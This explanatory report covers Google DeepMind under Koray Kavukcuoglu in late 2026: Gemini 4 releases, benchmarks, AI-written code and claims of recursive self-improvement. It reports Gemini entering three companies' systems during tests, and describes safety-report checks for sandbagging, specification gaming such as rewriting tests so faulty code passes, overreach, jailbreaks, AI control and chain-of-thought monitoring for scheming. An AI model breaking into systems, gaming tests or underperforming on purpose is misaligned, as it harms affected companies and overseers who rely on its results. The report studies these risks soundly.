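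## August to December 2026: Gemini 4 and the first months in charge

DeepMind used to give each large scientific problem its own team, such as the one that built AlphaFold and the one that worked on nuclear fusion. In November 2026 Kavukcuoglu said on DeepMind's podcast that the laboratory was replacing this arrangement with a general approach to both science and products, according to *Deepmind*, a German summary of the interview (Schock, 2026).

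### Changes inside the laboratory

In August, Pichai had put Kavukcuoglu in charge of research without making clear how much of the laboratory's science that included. If scientists now work mainly with the same general models as everyone else, most of their research becomes part of his main job. An improvement in Gemini's reasoning can then help a chemist as well as a programmer, and fewer separate projects compete for chips. But some problems may still need a specialized system like AlphaFold. It is unclear how many teams the change affects.

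Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times, in an interview published on 29 November, that he and Hassabis still worked together very closely, but he acknowledged that Hassabis's priorities had moved away from research on leading language models. The source for these remarks is Morris (2026), *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, the Arabic version of the article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan.

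Some of those other priorities show in the work of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI. Hassabis introduced it with Shane Legg and the Google executive James Manyika. One essay evaluates eleven economic policies for dealing with disruption caused by AI. In another, the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers must remain able to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, so they can watch for scheming and deception. The institute's work is similar to the work on AGI and society that Alphabet described for Hassabis in August, although the institute may be older than his new role.

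Kavukcuoglu played down the loss of Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer. He told Morris that such moves were very common in AI, that the three were still close friends, and that the laboratory's results showed its work had not suffered. He also said it was still attracting remarkable people from outside and that developing its own star researchers was its greatest strength, but he gave no names or numbers to support this. The results are weak evidence too, because the laboratory was planning the models behind them while all three men still worked there.

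As chief AI architect, he also helps to settle disputes over Google's scarce AI chips. Google Cloud's leaders had hoped in August that he would ease tension over the chips. He told Morris that teams would inevitably compete for computing power and budgets, but this was not a zero-sum game because each part of the business helped the others. That may be true over several years, but it does not help a team short of chips today.

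Morris says Kavukcuoglu moved to California in 2025, not 2026 as Bloomberg had reported, and that he wanted to be closer to the company's leaders, especially Brin. If Morris is right, Kavukcuoglu may already have been in Mountain View when Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. That would weaken the claim that Google's best recent model came out while its leaders were still on two continents.

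### The September summit

On 2 September, Montti (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* on an interview in which Kavukcuoglu described how Gemini was moving beyond answering questions and towards completing tasks for its users. Google had fallen behind in coding and office agents, so he was also describing what he had to fix.

On 23 September, he spoke at AI Agenda Live, The Information's summit in San Francisco. Jessica Lessin, the publication's founder and editor in chief, interviewed him about Google's AI strategy and when autonomous systems would arrive. The recording is called *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*.

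His main news was that Gemini 4 was close to release, The Information reported in *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. He confirmed that the model was already in post-training and could come out well before the end of the year, according to *Gemini 4 arrive bien plus tôt que prévu* (Golberg, 2026). Google had told investors only in July that the main training had begun.

Golberg adds that Google had still not given an exact date, test results or conditions of access. The caution made sense after the missed deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro, but Google announced the model a week later.

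### Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

Kavukcuoglu announced the first Gemini 4 model himself on 30 September. His post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), presents it as a frontier model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense".

Google first released Argon only to trusted cyber defenders, without the restrictions on hacking tasks that it puts on its models for other users. Developers, businesses and consumers had to wait, according to Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so the delay gave defenders a chance to repair some first. But the general release followed 13 days later, on 13 October, which left very little time to find flaws in important software, fix them and distribute the repairs.

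Three more models followed by the middle of November:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September to cyber defenders, 13 October generally | Programming, office work and cyber defense |
| Carbon | 28 October | Hard problems that need long reasoning |
| Hydrogen | Mid-November | Fast answers to everyday tasks |
| Neon | 18 November | Complex programming and business work at a moderate price |

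*DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, is the source for the descriptions of the last three, and it places Neon between Carbon and Hydrogen in both ability and cost. Developers can use Neon through the paid service of Google AI Studio, the company's website for people who build on its models. It costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An agent that reads 200,000 tokens of a company's code and writes 20,000 tokens in reply would cost 90 cents, with 60 cents for reading and 30 cents for writing.

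Accounts of the pace differ because they start counting on different days. *Google 7週連發4款模型 主管揭密靠AI自我迭代突破* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, counts four models in seven weeks from the announcement of Argon. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) counts five weeks from Argon's general release.

#### Results against Anthropic and OpenAI

With Argon's general release, Google published a table comparing the model with OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus and Fable on 19 tests. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, found that Argon had the highest score on 13 tests, tied for first on one and trailed on five. Google chose the tests and measured ten of Argon's scores itself. Companies do this routinely, but it tends to make the new model look better than it is.

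The audit found an outside check for only one of Google's main claims. Argon led the Vals Index, an independent ranking, by 1.9 points over a model that Google had left off its own chart. Even this narrow lead was a large change from August, when Artificial Analysis ranked Google's best released model behind those of at least five other developers. The two rankings use different tests, but that is unlikely to explain so big a jump.

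Morris and Faisal both report that Gemini returned to the top of AI rankings in November, though neither says which rankings. Kavukcuoglu told Morris that he was most optimistic about Neon because it combined a good price with good performance. Neon had set daily usage records in Antigravity and the Gemini app. He declined to give user numbers or market shares, so the size of these records is unknown.

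商傳媒 reports that after Neon's release, customers on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to models from many companies, spent more on Google's models than on OpenAI's. Switching models is easy there, so spending quickly reflects which ones programmers like. It is a poor guide to the whole market, because many large companies buy directly from the companies that make the models.

Investors were harder to win over. Morris reports that in October, the month of Argon's general release, Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day because of doubts about its plan to spend $205 billion on AI that year. It had lost much less on the day of Kavukcuoglu's appointment. This time investors worried about whether the spending would pay off, and a better model would resolve that only if people bought enough of it. Google's executives hoped that the new models would win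 back users and raise profits, at a time when AI might reduce the company's earnings from search.

### How much of Gemini 4 was his doing

By Kavukcuoglu's account, the decisive choices came before his promotion. He told Morris that no sudden change had made the laboratory good. Six or seven months earlier, he said, he and his colleagues had decided which investments they needed, and these had paid off one after another. Counting back from late November puts those decisions in April or May 2026.

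He was already overseeing Gemini's development, so he deserves a good deal of credit for the model, but mostly for work he did before his promotion. He shares that credit with Brin and with his three co-leads, who had not yet left.

After 5 August, Kavukcuoglu had the final say over the last stages, including post-training and when and to whom to release the models. Coding agents depend heavily on post-training, so Argon's strength in programming may owe more to work done in the autumn than the date of its main training suggests. Decisions may also have come faster with one person in charge, but nobody can know how Gemini 4 would have turned out under Hassabis.

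The research firm SemiAnalysis misjudged the timing in the other direction when it wrote in August that Gemini was finished, that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory and that its chances had fallen back to zero. Google was already training Gemini 4. Gemini researchers told Morris that they had put the report up at their desks as motivation. After regaining the lead, they demanded that SemiAnalysis withdraw it.

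For outsiders, Gemini 4 is an incomplete test of Kavukcuoglu as head of the laboratory, because released models reflect decisions made many months earlier. The next generation will be the first that he has led from the beginning without the three other co-leads.

### The Argon safety report

On the day of Argon's general release, Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details and applies the Frontier Safety Framework to the model.

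#### Tests for severe risks

Google examined how people might misuse Argon for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, for cyberattacks, and for harmful manipulation. For each, its staff described who might cause harm and how, then compared the model's abilities with the framework's critical level. Outside testers also examined all three areas.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, Google also applied the framework's lower "tracked" level and looked at whether the model could recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it. A model that did this would seem less dangerous than it is, and developers might release it with too few protections.

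The report treats loss of human control as a separate risk. It assesses the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people want. The assessment covers cheating, "specification gaming" and "overreach". Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a task while missing its purpose, for example by rewriting a test so that faulty software passes. Overreach means going beyond what the model has permission to do.

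Google found that using AI in AI research had produced "no significant end-to-end acceleration", meaning that the whole process, from the first idea to a finished model, had not become significantly faster. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. These findings suggest that Argon was below both of the framework's critical levels for AI research.

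#### Protections

Google builds protections into the model's training, runs other safeguards as it answers, and monitors use after release, taking action against accounts that break its rules. Google used jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's restrictions, to test its safeguards against cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm. It graded the jailbreaks by severity, which is useful because one that yields a single vague answer matters far less than one that produces detailed instructions every time.

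The report also describes "trusted access" for selected users and names a scheme called the Fairwind Program. This is probably how the cyber defenders got Argon without the usual restrictions. The arrangement depends on choosing trustworthy and careful users, since anyone selected would have a model with fewer barriers to misuse.

Another set of measures, called AI control, aims to limit the damage a model can do even if its training has failed to make it trustworthy. Developers monitor the model's actions and block dangerous ones.

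In September 2026, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of real companies during tests. The Indian Express put the number at three in its report *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Kavukcuoglu was in charge by the time Google confirmed this, but the tests may have started before he took over.

The control measures and the checks for overreach in the Argon report address this kind of behavior, but it is unclear whether the laboratory added either because of the break-ins. The incidents show why monitoring has to begin during testing, because a model can cause harm outside the company before anyone has decided whether to release it.

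### How much of the code AI writes

The best-known numbers from the safety report concern programming. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives all of them, and Faisal gives some. They measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 75% | Production code, the code in real use, that AI wrote | How good or important that code was |
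| 44% in April, 91% in September | Code changes that were mostly the work of AI | How large the changes were |
| About 88% | Code changes that needed repeated guidance or contributions from people | How long the people spent on them |

A code change is one batch of edits that a programmer submits to the shared software, which may correct one line or add a new function. The News International said the changes behind the rise from 44% to 91% had "nearly 75% AI involvement", and Faisal said they had heavy AI input. Google most likely counts a change once AI has written about three quarters of it.

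On that reading, the figures are consistent. If all changes were the same size, and AI wrote exactly 75% of each change in the 91% and none of the others, it would have written about 68% of all the code (0.91 × 0.75). AI probably wrote much more than the 75% minimum in many changes, so a total above 75% is plausible.

If the 88% and 91% figures describe the same set of changes, AI did between 3 and 12 of every 100 changes with little human help. AI did most of the work on 91 of every 100, and only 12 went through without repeated help from people. All 12 could be among AI's 91, but as many as 9 could be changes that people mostly wrote, which would leave 3 for AI.

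By September, programmers at Google had mostly stopped typing code themselves, but they were still explaining, correcting and adding to what AI produced, which the headline number doesn't show. The share of changes that people mostly wrote fell from 56% in April to 9% in September.

### Did self-improvement speed up the releases?

In the interview of 29 November, Kavukcuoglu attributed both Gemini's recent gains and the faster releases to recursive self-improvement, though the phrase may not be his. Faisal notes that the article never directly quotes him using it and gives no figure for how much the technique helped. Posts on social media made much stronger claims, and some announced that DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI. Faisal cites a check of eight such claims against the newspaper's text, which supported only three.

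Kavukcuoglu had been more specific on the laboratory's podcast, published on 19 November. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, he said that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and used it to run experiments. Schock adds that the agents plan these experiments and evaluate the results themselves. But Kavukcuoglu said the laboratory was still far from a complete loop, in which systems would develop one generation after another without people.

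#### What the code figures show about speed

Having AI write a larger share of the code does not shorten a project by the same proportion, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a team spends two weeks of a ten-week research project writing code and the other eight running experiments, waiting for chips and deciding what the results mean. If AI halved the coding time, the project would take nine weeks, and if AI wrote all the code instantly, it would take eight.

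An earlier result from Google shows the same effect. Faisal reports that AlphaEvolve, the laboratory's coding agent, made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster in 2025, but this cut total training time by only about 1%. That part can only have taken up about a twentieth of the training time, so improving it further would save little more time.

The agents described on the podcast are better evidence for Kavukcuoglu's claim than the code figures, because they work on the experiments, which take up most of the eight remaining weeks in this example. If they can choose good experiments and discard bad ones overnight, they could save much more time than a faster programmer could. How much time they save is unknown. Radar Digital reports that Google did not disclose what share of computing power the agents control or how much of the recent improvement comes from automated research.

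#### Other explanations for the pace

Four releases in a few weeks are also a poor measure of research speed. Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon belong to the same generation and differ in how they balance speed and depth, so Google could develop them side by side and release them one at a time. The time between generations would be a better measure, but Gemini 4 has no successor yet.

Kavukcuoglu gave Morris two other reasons for Google's recovery: the bets from the spring, and the company's ownership of everything from chips and data centers to finished products. OpenAI and Anthropic were also developing self-improving systems, and a start-up called Recursive had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion to work on them, according to 商傳媒. A method that all the leading laboratories use may explain why the whole field is moving faster, but it explains Google's gain on the others only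 if Google got more out of it than they did.

The strongest evidence against a large effect is Google's own October finding of no significant end-to-end acceleration. The two statements can both be true. The safety report covered work on Argon and its code figures stop in September, so agents may have become more useful by late November. A modest gain might also be welcome to someone planning releases but not count as significant in a risk assessment.

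The two statements also had different audiences. A finding of substantial acceleration would have obliged Google to consider stricter security for the model, while an executive speaking to a financial newspaper has a strong incentive to make the company's work sound fast. The safety report is more persuasive on this point because its claim is definite and covers the entire process. AI probably shortened some stages of the work on Gemini 4, but there is no good evidence that it was the main reason for the faster releases.

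### The promise of human oversight

Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Google would never completely give up human oversight of self-improving AI, because of the danger of losing control of a superintelligence. He also called being at the frontier "priority zero" and said the company's constant aim was to reach AGI before anyone else.

The promise of human oversight rules out only a laboratory with no oversight at all. Google would keep it if experts checked every experiment, or if a single manager approved a finished model once a year. Kavukcuoglu did not say which decisions would stay with people, how much the overseers would need to understand, or whether they could stop the work. Google can also drop the promise, as it did in 2025 with its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

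The 88% figure is a weak check on the promise because it measures help with programming. An engineer who tells an agent three times to fix the same error is guiding it, but may not be looking for signs of deception or sabotage. The figure would fall if people became less involved, but it could also fall for the harmless reason that the agents needed less help.

His idea of AGI suggests less supervision, at least by users. According to Schock, he said on the podcast that there would never be a benchmark for AGI, and that it would instead be recognised by people's willingness to leave decisions to AI products. Researchers who use such products in their own work will also be tempted to leave decisions to them, particularly when a competitor is close behind and the agents are usually right.

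Outsiders could test a commitment that listed the steps that always need a person's approval, such as giving agents more computing power or starting to train a new generation. The Frontier Safety Framework does not fill this gap, because it requires no safeguards for a model's further development, where agents are now running experiments.
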